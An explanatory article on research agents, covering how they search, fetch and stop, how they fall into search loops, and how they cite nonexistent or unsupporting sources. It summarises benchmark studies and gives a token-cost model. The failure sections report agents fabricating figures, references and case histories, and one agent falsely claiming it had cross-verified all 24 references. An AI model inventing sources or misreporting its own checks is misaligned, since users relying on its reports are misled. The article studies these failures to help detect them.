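# How research agents get stuck in search loops and cite sources that do not exist, and how users detect and stop them

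## What is a research agent, and how does it work?

A research agent is a language model that repeatedly searches, opens documents and decides what to do next, then writes an answer or report with citations. The user enters a question and receives several pages some minutes later. An ordinary chatbot replies in one go, using what it learned in training or a few passages retrieved at the start. A research agent may run dozens of searches, using the results of each to word the next. This helps with questions whose answers are spread over many pages, but the agent can also keep searching long after the results have stopped helping, and its report can cite sources that do not exist.

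The main products in late 2026 are deep research in ChatGPT, the Research feature of Claude, and Gemini Deep Research, which also has a more exhaustive version, Deep Research Max. Their makers describe them in *Deep research in ChatGPT* (OpenAI), *Use research on Claude* (Anthropic) and *Gemini Deep Research agent* (Google). Google estimates that a typical task with Gemini Deep Research takes about 80 searches and costs the developer $1 to $3, while one with Max takes up to 160 searches and costs $3 to $7.

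### Search, fetch, stop

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a research agent's work to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet (the line or two of text under a search result). A fetch retrieves the text of the page at one address. When the agent stops, it gathers no more material and writes its answer.

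Searching and fetching give an agent very different evidence. A search snippet can show that a page is on the right subject but leave out the fact the user wants. Yu and colleagues treat heavy reliance on snippets as an error in its own right, in which the agent never opens the page and either keeps rewording its query or gives up early.

The agent chooses each action from a history. In the paper's notation, the history at step *t* is

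*h*ₜ = (*q*, *o*₁…*o*ₜ, *a*₁…*a*ₜ₋₁)

where *q* is the question, the *o*'s are the results so far and the *a*'s are the actions so far. A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next except the text it receives, so this history is the agent's working memory of the run. A name that turns up at step 2 can go into the query at step 3. Mistakes travel by the same route. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail*, a 2026 study of agents that collect facts from several pages at once, notes that an early assumption can persist through many later actions, by which time the final answer no longer shows where the trouble began; *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) therefore examines whole runs as well as answers.

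### One question, five steps

A run's trace is a log of every query, page opened, result and stated reason, in order. Suppose a user asks when the lighthouse at Skerrin Point, an invented place, changed from oil to electric light, and who paid for the change. The trace could look like this.

| Step | Action | Stated reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search: "Skerrin Point lighthouse electric light" | Get an overview | Ten results, with a tourism page at the top; its snippet mentions an old oil lamp |
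| 2 | Fetch: the tourism page | The snippet has no date | Conversion in 1934; the harbour board ran the light; nothing on cost |
| 3 | Search: "Skerrin harbour board lighthouse conversion 1934 cost" | Find out who paid | Six results, including the board's annual report for 1935 |
| 4 | Fetch: the annual report | It should have the accounts | The board paid £2,100; the electric light first shone in March 1935 |
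| 5 | Stop | Both halves of the question have an answer | The agent writes "March 1935, at the harbour board's expense" and links to the annual report |

Nobody could have written the step 3 query at the outset, because the year and the harbour board came from the page at step 2. Step 4 then showed that the year was wrong. If the agent had stopped after step 2, it would have reported the wrong date and left half the question unanswered. Answering before finding the necessary evidence is called premature stopping, and it is the opposite error to searching for too long.

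Real traces have similar entries. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* describes the record of a run as a list of web actions, each a search, the opening of a page or a lookup within a page, followed by the final message with its citations. OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API* adds that developers can read summaries of the model's reasoning between actions, and that each citation includes a title, a URL and the exact part of the report it is attached to. ChatGPT users get an activity history and a list of the sources used. However, the model generates its stated reason for an action as text alongside the action, and that reason may not be what led to it.

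### The software around the model

The model only produces text, so to run a search it writes a request in an agreed format. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, reads the request, runs the search, adds the result to the trace and calls the model again with the longer trace. If the model gets the format wrong, the harness cannot extract an action. Yu and colleagues count these failures separately from poor choices about what to search for.

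Since every action passes through the harness, the harness can also enforce limits. OpenAI lets developers cap the number of tool calls in a run and describes the cap as the main way to control cost and delay. Google limits its agent to 60 minutes per task and expects most tasks to finish within 20. These limits apply even if the model ignores an instruction such as "stop when you have enough".

The history also has to fit into the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at one step. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the limit for Claude's Research feature at that time as 200,000 tokens. The system cuts off text beyond the limit, so the agent in charge saves its research plan to a separate memory before the searching starts. After such a cut, an early query may still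 be in the trace, where a person can read it, but the model chooses its next action without it.

Dividing the work among several agents reduces how much each context window has to hold. In the system that Anthropic describes, a lead agent splits the question into parts and starts several sub-agents, each with its own context window and its own searches. The sub-agents work in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent then decides whether it needs more research, in which case it can start more sub-agents or change its strategy. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a request for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The divided system found the answers after a single agent, searching slowly and in sequence, had failed to.

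Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a system with several agents about fifteen times as many. Sub-agents can also duplicate one another's work. Given a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, two sub-agents investigated the same current supply chains while another researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis. This repetition is hard to detect from any single trace, because each sub-agent's searches may look sensible on their own.

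### From finding a source to citing it

In the lighthouse example, the agent opened the annual report and then linked to it. But nothing in the cycle of search, fetch and stop guarantees that an agent has opened the sources it cites. The model generates citations as text, so it can write a title or web address that none of its searches returned.

Some systems cite sources as they write, while others add citations after drafting. *C²-Cite* (2026), a paper on training models to cite, describes the first approach as efficient but dependent on how well the model follows the required format, and the second as needing more computation because it adds a processing stage. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets and found a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness. Retrieval was the main influence on citation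 quality in both, so the choice of approach cannot make up for poor searching.

Claude's Research feature, as Anthropic described it in 2025, adds citations after the report is drafted. Once the lead agent has enough material, the system passes the documents and the draft to a separate CitationAgent, which works out where each citation belongs. Anthropic's stated aim is for every claim to be properly attributed, and having the documents at hand helps the agent do this. But sentences are written before they are matched to sources, so a statement that came from the model's general knowledge, or from a sub-agent's faulty summary, can reach the citation stage looking like all the others. The CitationAgent then has to find a document that fits or leave the statement uncited.

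A harness could close part of this gap by rejecting any address that does not appear in the trace. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, suggest that OpenAI's agent may do something like this, but they had no access to its internals and could not confirm it. Even a strict rule would show only that the agent had come across the page, not that the page supports the sentence that cites it.

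### Search loops and useful persistence

A search loop is a run of similar searches that brings in nothing new. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a human review of agents' runs, has a very similar category called "search repetition", in which an agent repeats or rewords queries without converging on verifiable evidence. It has a separate label for repeating an identical action in an identical state. A loop can therefore consist entirely of differently worded queries, which a simple check for duplicates would miss.

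Persistence can look much like a loop for a while. If the search at step 3 had found nothing, the agent might have tried the harbour board's name on its own, then an older name for the headland, then the local newspaper, which led it to the annual report. The failed searches would have been worth running because each tried a different route. But if the agent searches for "who paid for Skerrin Point electric light", "Skerrin Point electric light funding" and "Skerrin Point lighthouse electricity funded by", and gets the same tourism page every time, it is in a loop, though nobody could have known that from the first query alone.

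Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* that one useless result is weak evidence that a source has failed, since a reworded query may succeed. The case for stopping grows stronger with each consecutive useless result, and the count should start again whenever something useful turns up. In one of their experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a search tool that the researchers had deliberately broken. The model described every result as irrelevant and at the sixth step recalled a fact that bore on the answer, yet it kept searching until it had used all eight actions in its budget. When the harness forced it to answer after five useless results in a row, it answered correctly.

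Over-searching is a wider term for continuing to search when the extra cost is out of proportion to the gain in correctness. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to unnecessary searches, which raise costs and can make the answer worse. If the agent had read the annual report and then opened six histories of the lighthouse to confirm a settled date, it would have been over-searching but not in a loop, since every page was new.

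### Three kinds of bad citation

Anthropic reports that its early agents searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist. Such searches waste time and money, but the user can at least see that they found nothing. When an agent cites a nonexistent source, the reference looks like any other.

A non-existent source is a cited paper, page or court case that never existed. If the lighthouse report had credited its date to a made-up 1978 book, *Lamps of the Skerrin Coast*, that book would be a non-existent source. A stale link is an address that once led to a real page and no longer does. For example, the harbour board might rebuild its website, so that the old address of the annual report returns an error. An unsupported citation credits a claim to a real source that does not contain it. For example, the report might cite the tourism page for the £2,100 figure, though that page doesn't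 mention cost.

Stale links and invented addresses both return an error, so a reader can't tell them apart by clicking. Rao and colleagues separate them with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They class a dead address as stale if the archive holds a copy from any date, and as hallucinated, meaning made up by a model, if it holds none. The archive is incomplete, however, and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which applies a similar test, treats an address with no archived copy as likely rather than definitely invented.

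Checking a link does not show whether the cited source exists, because an agent can cite a real paper with a wrong link or an invented title with a working one. Rao and colleagues measure only the links and leave made-up bibliographic details, such as wrong authors, for separate study.

A citation can pass the easiest checks without supporting its claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) check whether each citation's link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the specific claim. The tourism page opens and is about the right lighthouse, but it doesn't contain the £2,100 figure, which a reader would discover only by looking for it on the page.

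## Which failures are most common when agents do document research?

Researchers who grade long reports most often find invented or unsupported content, while those who follow agents looking for one obscure fact mostly find search problems, such as poor queries and answers given too early. Both groups count search loops and non-existent sources within broader categories, so neither failure has a separate rate.

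### Invented content in finished reports

The AI Agent Team at OPPO, a Chinese phone maker, examined about 1,000 reports for *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025). The team ran commercial and open research agents on FINDER, a test it wrote with 100 research tasks and 419 checklist items for grading the reports. It used the results to build DEFT, a list of 14 failure types in three groups.

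| Group | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 28.14% | Shallow analysis 11.09%; misunderstood request 10.55%; rigid planning 5.60%; narrow analysis 0.90% |
| Retrieval | 33.10% | Too little information gathered 16.30%; failure to verify 8.72%; poor integration of sources 2.91%; poor presentation of evidence 2.91%; poor use of information found 2.26% |
| Generation | 38.76% | Fabricated content 18.95%; wrong format or style 10.73%; lack of rigour 4.31%; padding 2.51%; poor structure 2.26% |

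These are shares of all recorded failures, so the table does not show that 18.95% of reports contained fabrication.

Five language models from different companies did the first round of coding, matching each failure to an existing concept or adding a new one. Merging and pruning left 51 concepts, which people and models then grouped into the 14 types over three rounds. In each round, three human experts independently labelled a sample of 24 or 54 records and spent about five hours settling their disagreements. The team also tested the list on 36 records from two agents it had held back and found no failure that needed a new type.

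Four experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged reports from those two agents. The team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The averages were 0.82 and 0.85 for the two agents, and individual groups ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. That is good agreement, but the team gives no figure for fabrication on its own.

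A model that checks reports for fabrication can mistake new things for invented ones if its knowledge is outdated. One example is a sample analysis that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for the first round of coding. In a report on plugins for the note-taking program Obsidian, it listed "Obsidian Bases" as invented software and two events dated July 2025 as false future events. But Bases is a real feature that Obsidian introduced in 2025, and July had passed months before the team published.

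Fabricated content includes invented data, methods and case histories as well as references. In one essay, an agent wrote that the investor Duan Yongping's family fund had an audited annual return of 30.2% over twenty years, although such figures are not generally public. Citing non-existent sources can also count as failure to verify. In a report on AI counselling, an agent claimed to have cross-verified all 24 references, but several had dead links or pointed to entries missing from the medical archive PubMed Central.

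Some FINDER tasks may have encouraged invention. One required interviews with five to eight industry experts, which a search agent cannot conduct. Fabrication also correlated with gathering too little information, where the agent relies on its existing knowledge instead of searching. For example, when OpenManus, an open agent, was asked to review recent research on gene transfer between species, most of the work it cited dated from 2015 or earlier.

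Yu and colleagues also found unsupported content in long reports, but its frequency differed greatly between two systems. They gave each system 100 tasks and had GPT-5 judge the whole traces. They call this problem synthesis hallucination, meaning that the agent fills gaps in its evidence with claims its sources do not support. The other two categories are goal drifting, in which the report departs from the user's question or instructions, and one that covers ignored contradictions and over-reliance on one source.

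| Result, out of 100 reports | Open Deep Research, with GPT-5 | Step Deep Research, with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 44 | 13 |
| Synthesis hallucination | 25 | 80 |
| Goal drifting | 51 | 7 |
| Ignored contradictions or relied on one source | 10 | 23 |

A report can have several failures. Of the 80 Step Deep Research reports with synthesis hallucination, 60 had no other failure, whereas 20 of the 25 from Open Deep Research had also drifted from the task. The systems differ in software and model, so the comparison cannot show which caused the gap. One system also ran on GPT-5, the model used as the judge, which may have raised that system's score.

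Synthesis hallucination can also happen when the source exists. In one run about the economic effects of small airports, the agent failed to open several of the studies it cited but still reported precise figures from them, including a count of 18,377 jobs at one airport.

### Poor queries and premature stopping

For questions with short, known answers, Yu and colleagues ran two models, MiroThinker-30B and GPT-5-mini, with the same search and fetch tools. GPT-5 compared each trace with the correct answer and looked for premature stopping, heavy reliance on snippets (labelled surface-level skimming) and three other failures:

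- **Ineffective query:** the agent's searches are too vague or miss the point, or it repeats nearly the same query after useless results.
- **Rabbit hole:** the agent spends several steps on barely relevant pages, or goes round in circles, without backing out. The instructions to the judge set the minimum at three steps.
- **Observation neglect:** the agent retrieves useful evidence but does not use it.

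The questions came from four benchmarks, or standard test sets. BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh, have questions about hard-to-find facts, GAIA has questions that require several steps of reasoning and tool use, and XBench-DS tests repeated searching in Chinese. Each cell gives the number of runs for MiroThinker, then for GPT-5-mini.

| Label | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-zh | GAIA | XBench-DS |
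|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 17 / 14 | 45 / 27 | 64 / 53 | 72 / 19 |
| Ineffective query | 47 / 41 | 25 / 20 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Premature stopping | 4 / 20 | 1 / 38 | 12 / 41 | 1 / 75 |
| Rabbit hole | 9 / 3 | 8 / 0 | 7 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| Surface-level skimming | 17 / 20 | 9 / 14 | 5 / 4 | 3 / 0 |
| Observation neglect | 12 / 2 | 8 / 1 | 12 / 1 | 18 / 2 |

GPT-5-mini stopped prematurely in 174 of its 403 runs, against 18 for MiroThinker. MiroThinker more often overlooked evidence it had already found, in 50 runs against 6 for GPT-5-mini. The two differed less in how often their queries were ineffective, which GPT-5 blamed for 79 of MiroThinker's runs and 67 of GPT-5-mini's, although Yu and colleagues describe MiroThinker as willing to keep searching but held back by poor queries.

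A search loop could count as either an ineffective query or a rabbit hole. Both labels also cover runs without a loop, so adding their counts would overstate how often loops occur.

The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight. MiroThinker's counts add up to 106 on BrowseComp and 96 on BrowseComp-zh, though each set had 100 questions. The printed instructions to the judge do not define skimming or observation neglect, and the paper gives no agreement rate between GPT-5 and human reviewers.

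When an agent stops searching too early, its answer can look like a careful negative finding. *SciExplore* (2026), a test of agents on scientific questions, describes a run in which an agent looked for a link between mutations in the RNLS gene and amyloid deposits in the brain. Its search was reasonable, but it saw no direct match on the first page of results and concluded that no such evidence existed. It could have looked up the condition in a catalogue of genetic studies and then checked for the gene. A user who received only the answer would not know that the agent had based it on one page of results.

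An agent that stops early can still give a correct answer. On XBench-DS, GPT-5 judged only 19 of GPT-5-mini's runs to be free of errors, yet 41 runs ended in a correct answer. At least 22 correct answers therefore came from runs with a labelled failure, which checking only the answers would have missed.

Technical errors were also common, but they poorly predicted whether an agent would answer correctly. Only 28% of MiroThinker's steps on GAIA were free of technical errors, which often came from using the wrong tool, but it still answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, 75% of steps were free of technical errors, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Yu and colleagues found that agents often recovered from a failed action by trying something else.

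### Errors hidden behind a finished answer

Agents often make mistakes even in successful runs. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues collected 2,790 traces and marked the passages where an unsupported or mistaken judgment affected the path to the answer. Language models flagged possible errors, and human experts checked them against the full trace. The researchers found at least one error in 67.7% of all runs and 36.9% of successful ones.

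Missing evidence was the most frequent error, but runs failed more often when they contained certain rarer errors, such as skipping a necessary check or settling on one candidate answer too soon. Wang and colleagues do not count an unsuccessful search as an error, and they treat rewordings of a query as part of the same passage. An agent could therefore waste thirty searches in a loop, reach the right answer and have no errors recorded.

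Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, trace errors through six research products, from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, xAI (Grok) and Salesforce. They break each run into individual actions and claims and sort the errors into four types, whose initials spell PING:

- **Propagation:** a later action builds on an earlier false claim.
- **Intent:** the agent misreads the request or ignores one of its conditions.
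- **Noise-induced:** the agent retrieves relevant evidence but neglects it among everything else it found.
- **Grounding:** a claim has no support in the retrieved material, or the agent credits it to a document that does not support it.

Grounding errors affected 22% to 32% of claims, depending on the product. Fabrication accounted for 10% to 15%, and the rest were claims credited to the wrong document. Propagation affected less than 2% of actions. In the Gemini and OpenAI products, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run.

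Zhan and colleagues chose 75 questions that had produced the most errors in two other agents and altered 25 more to have no answer, so these rates are not averages for everyday use. To check the method, two people independently labelled about 8,800 items from 20 other runs. They agreed closely (κ = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers used their labels to refine the automatic judge.

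Questions without answers can reward an agent for stopping early. Salesforce's agent correctly rejected 80% of these questions but answered none of the 25 comparable questions that had answers. Gemini answered 12% of the answerable questions and rejected none of the unanswerable ones. A test with only one kind of question would make one of these agents look much better than it is.

### Why the percentages differ so much

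The stage at which a run goes wrong depends heavily on the task. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 300 problems from each of several benchmarks and used GPT-4.1 and human experts to label each failed run by the earliest stage at which it became unrecoverable. Exploration, meaning the choice of what to pursue, accounted for about 78% of failures on BrowseComp but only about 6% on GAIA, where more runs failed while putting the answer together.

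BrowseComp questions leave more directions open than GAIA questions. When Zhou and colleagues ran the same question five times, the overlap between the runs' queries, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third on BrowseComp, but stayed above 0.54 on GAIA. BrowseComp runs succeeded most often when the agent both searched for specific candidates and changed direction fairly often. The success rate was only 25% when agents searched for specific candidates but rarely changed direction, and 26% when they changed direction often without specific candidates.

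Which failures appear most common also depends on the labels available. Yu and colleagues attribute 41 of GPT-5-mini's 50 failures on GAIA to premature stopping. Zhou and colleagues have no such category, so they would have to label a similar run as something else, such as an exploration or synthesis failure. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, have a category for reaching the maximum number of steps, and note that such runs often begin with an earlier mistake. Among the 555 errors they studied, errors in finding sources were the most common, followed by reasoning errors. Even when two annotators had the same traces and reference solutions, on average only 63% of the errors one marked overlapped with the other's.

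Failure counts also depend on whether the judge sees only the finished report or the agent's full trace. A report can reveal a fabricated figure but may show no sign of the useless searches that preceded it. A trace shows those searches and whether the agent opened a source. This is partly why the OPPO team, which worked from reports, has no category for search loops, while Yu and colleagues can identify repeated queries.

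Most of the tested models are now old. The OPPO team's agents included the Deep Research versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, as well as open systems running on GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Wan and colleagues also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yu and colleagues used the more recent GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but newer models have replaced all of these too. The mix of failures is likely to keep changing with the models. Wang and colleagues ran all three of their models with the same search and page-reading services. GPT-5's first error was most often missing evidence, while Gemini's was more often mishandling a condition in the question, and Claude's first errors were more evenly split between the two.

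## What does a search loop look like, and what harm does it do?

An agent in a search loop may send the same query again, reword it without changing what it finds, keep looking for a source that does not exist, or run the same searches through several sub-agents. The most certain harm is waste, which grows faster than the number of searches because the model re-reads its history at every step. Loops can also use up the context window before the agent has answered. Agents stuck repeating other kinds of work have run up bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars. There is much weaker evidence that search loops overload websites or lead agents to exceed their permissions.

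### The forms a loop can take

FutureSearch's *How Deep Research Agents Fail*, an undated account of tests on early research products, describes Perplexity Deep Research trying to find the UK's total excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) per million people by the end of 2023. The agent ran essentially the same search six times. The figure was available from structured datasets such as Our World in Data's, so the agent needed to look elsewhere. Persistence helped on another question in the same tests, where Perplexity's agent kept searching and found the right source for a statistic about cybersecurity jobs, while OpenAI's gave up and named the wrong one.

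*DeLoop* (2026) gives the strictest definition of a loop: an agent repeats an earlier tool call, even once, with identical arguments and receives the same result. In the paper's example, an agent had to count clusters of servers on a grid, marking each server as it went. It ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so it got the same coordinates each time.

Near-duplicate queries fall outside that definition. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real session in which an agent broadened its query, narrowed it again, and then sent six versions that differed only in minor wording. Rewording often brings back the same pages. In *ITER* (2026), an analysis of 26,482 runs by the open agent Tongyi DeepResearch, each search returned ten documents. All ten were new on the first search, but an average of 7.6 were new on the second,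 6.6 on the third, and 3.9 from the eighth onward. Most of what the agent reads late in a run is therefore documents it has already retrieved, though this doesn't prove it is in a loop, since one of the new documents may be the right one.

An agent can also go back to an old query after trying a quite different one. In *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026), agents tended to alternate between substantially rewriting their queries and resubmitting earlier ones. Software that compares each query only with the one before it would miss these repeats.

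A search for a non-existent source can go on indefinitely, because no query can find it. If a user asked for *Lamps of the Skerrin Coast*, the made-up book from the lighthouse example, an agent could try the title, then the publisher, then library catalogues. Each failure would look the same as failing to find a rare book that does exist. Anthropic's 2025 account of such searches by its early agents includes no count or trace, so it doesn't show how common they were.

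According to the same account, early versions of the system started 50 sub-agents for simple questions, and the sub-agents distracted one another with too many updates. When the engineers watched the agents step by step, they also saw some continue after they had enough results. The duplicated searches on the semiconductor shortage came from the same period. Anthropic rewrote its agents' instructions in response, so Claude's current Research feature may not make these errors.

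### A loop around facts already found

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* has a definition designed for near-duplicates. A run contains a search loop if it meets all of these conditions:

- The agent makes at least five searches in a row.
- Every pair of those queries shares at least three content words, meaning words other than the likes of "the" and "of".
- None of the searches returns anything the agent had not already seen.
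- The run ends at the limit on rounds, or with an answer drawn from material found before the loop.

A round is one turn of acting and reading the result. The definition's last condition excludes loops that an agent breaks out of by finding something new.

One test question asked which editorial roles two computer scientists, H. V. Jagadish and Gerald Weber, held at the VLDB (Very Large Data Bases) journal in each year from 2010 to 2015. In round 3, one agent retrieved a page from DBLP, a computer science bibliography. In rounds 7 to 12, it searched for variants of "VLDB journal editorial board 2010-2015" and got the same DBLP page each time.

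A second agent spent 14 rounds on the question and reported finding nothing about the editorial board for any of the six years. Yet its searches had repeatedly shown that Jagadish was the founding editor-in-chief of PVLDB and Weber was its information director, which were the facts the researchers wanted. The agent was looking for the words "VLDB Journal editorial board" and discounted evidence worded differently.

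PVLDB publishes the VLDB conference's papers, and the VLDB Journal is a separate periodical, so the agent was right to treat them as distinct, though the researchers fault it for doing so. The question was loosely worded, and the agent had some reason to hesitate. But it could have reported the PVLDB roles and explained the difference, which would have helped the user more than another search or an empty answer.

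To see how often such loops occur, the researchers trained WebExplorer-8B, a small open model, separately on three sets of questions. One set was entirely human-checked, one was half human-checked and half synthetic (rebuilt automatically from older datasets), and one was two-thirds synthetic. They gave each resulting model 150 new questions under three limits on context and rounds. The percentages below are shares of imperfect runs, those without a fully correct answer.

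| Model | 16,000 tokens, 8 rounds | 16,000 tokens, 16 rounds | 64,000 tokens, 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 26% | 31% | 29% |
| Human-checked questions | 36% | 41% | 41% |
| Half synthetic | 41% | 41% | 40% |
| Two-thirds synthetic | 19% | 25% | 22% |

The three trained models looped in 25% to 41% of imperfect runs (middle column). That is 17% to 29% of all 150 runs, not counting any loops in runs that ended correctly.

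A larger context window helped with the VLDB question but did not stop the loop. When the researchers raised the window from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the first agent's score rose from 0.33 to 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit. The facts the agent had found early were still in the window when it wrote its answer. Across all 150 questions, however, the same change barely affected loop rates, and every trained model's average score fell slightly.

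Raising the limit from 8 rounds to 16 did not reduce loops either. The share of fully correct answers rose from 28.0% to 33.3% for the model trained mostly on synthetic questions but fell from 36.0% to 30.7% for the half-synthetic model. The trained models typically used only seven or eight rounds, and no more than 12 of their 150 runs reached the limit of 16, so a shortage of rounds explains few of the failures.

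The loop counts are inconsistent. The researchers state that no loops occurred on the synthetic test questions, but they report loops in 43 of the half-synthetic model's imperfect runs, and only 42 of its imperfect runs were on the human-checked questions. Either at least one loop occurred on a synthetic question, or the researchers did not follow their written definition when counting. WebExplorer-8B is also far smaller than the models in commercial research agents, whose loop rates could be quite different.

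### How often agents repeat a query

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, compared six larger open models on the same 830 hard questions. All six had the same search tool and the same collection of about 100,000 documents. The researchers measured how similar each query was to the previous one with the Jaccard index:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

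where *A* and *B* are the sets of words in the two queries. The index is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both together. A value of 0.85 or more counted as a repeat.

| Agent | Correct answers | Repeated queries | Median searches per question | Runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 5.0% | 33 | 12.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 1.5% | 30 | 38.0% |
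| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 0.4% | 19 | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 0.3% | 21 | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 0.8% | 22 | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 14 | 9.8% |

Tongyi DeepResearch's rate was 4.8% before the researchers excluded malformed searches, which the harness had rejected.

The index misses paraphrases, so these low rates do not show that loops are rare. Two queries from the lighthouse loop, "Skerrin Point electric light funding" and "Skerrin Point lighthouse electricity funded by", ask for the same thing but share only two of their nine distinct words, which gives an index of 0.22. Liu and Zhu count anything below 0.25 as a move to a new angle, so by their measure the second query is a new angle. The two would also fail the test of three shared content words in *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail*.

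Agents look much worse when their searches are judged by results instead of wording. Liu and Zhu used human judgments of which documents were relevant to each question to check whether each search, including any pages the agent opened before the next one, turned up new evidence. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches turned up none. Some of these returned relevant documents the agent had already seen, but more returned nothing relevant. Many of these searches were reasonable attempts at a new angle, so the true rate of looping is far lower.

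Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones. Their useful evidence arrived only slightly later than in correct runs, and most of the extra length came after the last useful find. The extra length is at least partly a result of failure, because an agent that hasn't found the answer has a reason to keep searching. These figures therefore don't show that long searching caused the wrong answers.

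Anthropic reported that the number of tokens an agent used explained 80% of the variance in scores on BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts. But across Liu and Zhu's six agents, accuracy had almost no relation to how much text had accumulated by the end of a run (*r* = 0.16, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When agents disagreed on a question, those that got it right had made 14 fewer searches on average. Both findings could be true, because Anthropic's system can use extra tokens to run sub-agents that investigate separate parts of a question, while a single agent that keeps rephrasing one query uses them on the same few pages.

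Ning and colleagues found far more repetition in real use. They studied 14.4 million requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a free search service for research agents, in the second half of 2025. A language model classed 32% of about 339,000 pairs of consecutive queries as identical or nearly so. The results of these pairs overlapped by 78% on average, compared with 7% when the agent moved to another aspect of the topic. The share of near-duplicates reached 43% by the ninth step in fact-finding sessions and was 18% overall in sessions that called for analysis.

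The repeated queries also drew little on what the agents had already found. When an agent narrowed its search, 78% of the new words in the query had appeared in earlier results. For near-duplicate queries, the average was 21%, though it is lowered by Ning and colleagues' choice to score a query with no new words as zero.

The 32% figure may overstate looping. The logs do not record which run each query came from, so the researchers grouped queries by network address, timing and similarity of meaning. If one machine ran the same question several times at once, this method could treat those runs as one and count their matching queries as repetition. The requests came from only 558 addresses, an average of about 26,000 each, so some clients were clearly running agents in bulk. The logs also contain no answers, and Ning and colleagues note that an agent could repeat a search as a cautious check.

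### Why a long loop costs so much

Suppose the opening prompt has *P* tokens and each step adds *s* more. Because the model re-reads the whole history each time, it takes in *P* tokens at the first step, *P* + *s* at the second, and *P* + (*k* − 1)*s* at step *k*. Over *n* steps, the total input is

*T*(*n*) = *nP* + *s* · *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

If a run starts with a prompt of 5,000 tokens and each step adds 3,000 more to the input, 10 steps process 50,000 + 135,000 = 185,000 input tokens in total. Forty steps process 200,000 + 2,340,000 = 2,540,000, nearly fourteen times as many for a run four times as long.

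A loop late in a run therefore uses more input tokens than the same loop early on. Six useless searches use 147,000 input tokens at steps 5 to 10 and 687,000 at steps 35 to 40. An early loop also adds to the input of every later step, because its results stay in the history. A useless 3,000-token result from step 10 adds another 90,000 input tokens by step 40.

Caching lowers the bill. The provider stores its processed version of the text that has not changed since the last call and charges less for reading it again. This suits agents well, since their history normally changes only at the end. If a new token costs *w* and a cached one costs *r*, the input bill becomes

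*C*(*n*) = *w*·*N* + *r*·(*T*(*n*) − *N*), with *N* = *P* + (*n* − 1)*s*

where *N* is the number of different tokens the model reads during the run. The last column below assumes that a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price and a new one costs the full price.

| Steps | Input tokens | New | Re-read | Tokens at full price that would cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 185,000 | 32,000 | 153,000 | 47,300 |
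| 20 | 670,000 | 62,000 | 608,000 | 122,800 |
| 40 | 2,540,000 | 122,000 | 2,418,000 | 363,800 |

At an illustrative $3 per million tokens, the 40-step run would cost $7.62 without caching and $1.09 with it. Even with caching, 40 steps cost almost eight times as much as 10. The formula leaves out the text the model writes and any fee per search, and it overstates the total if the harness shortens the history during the run.

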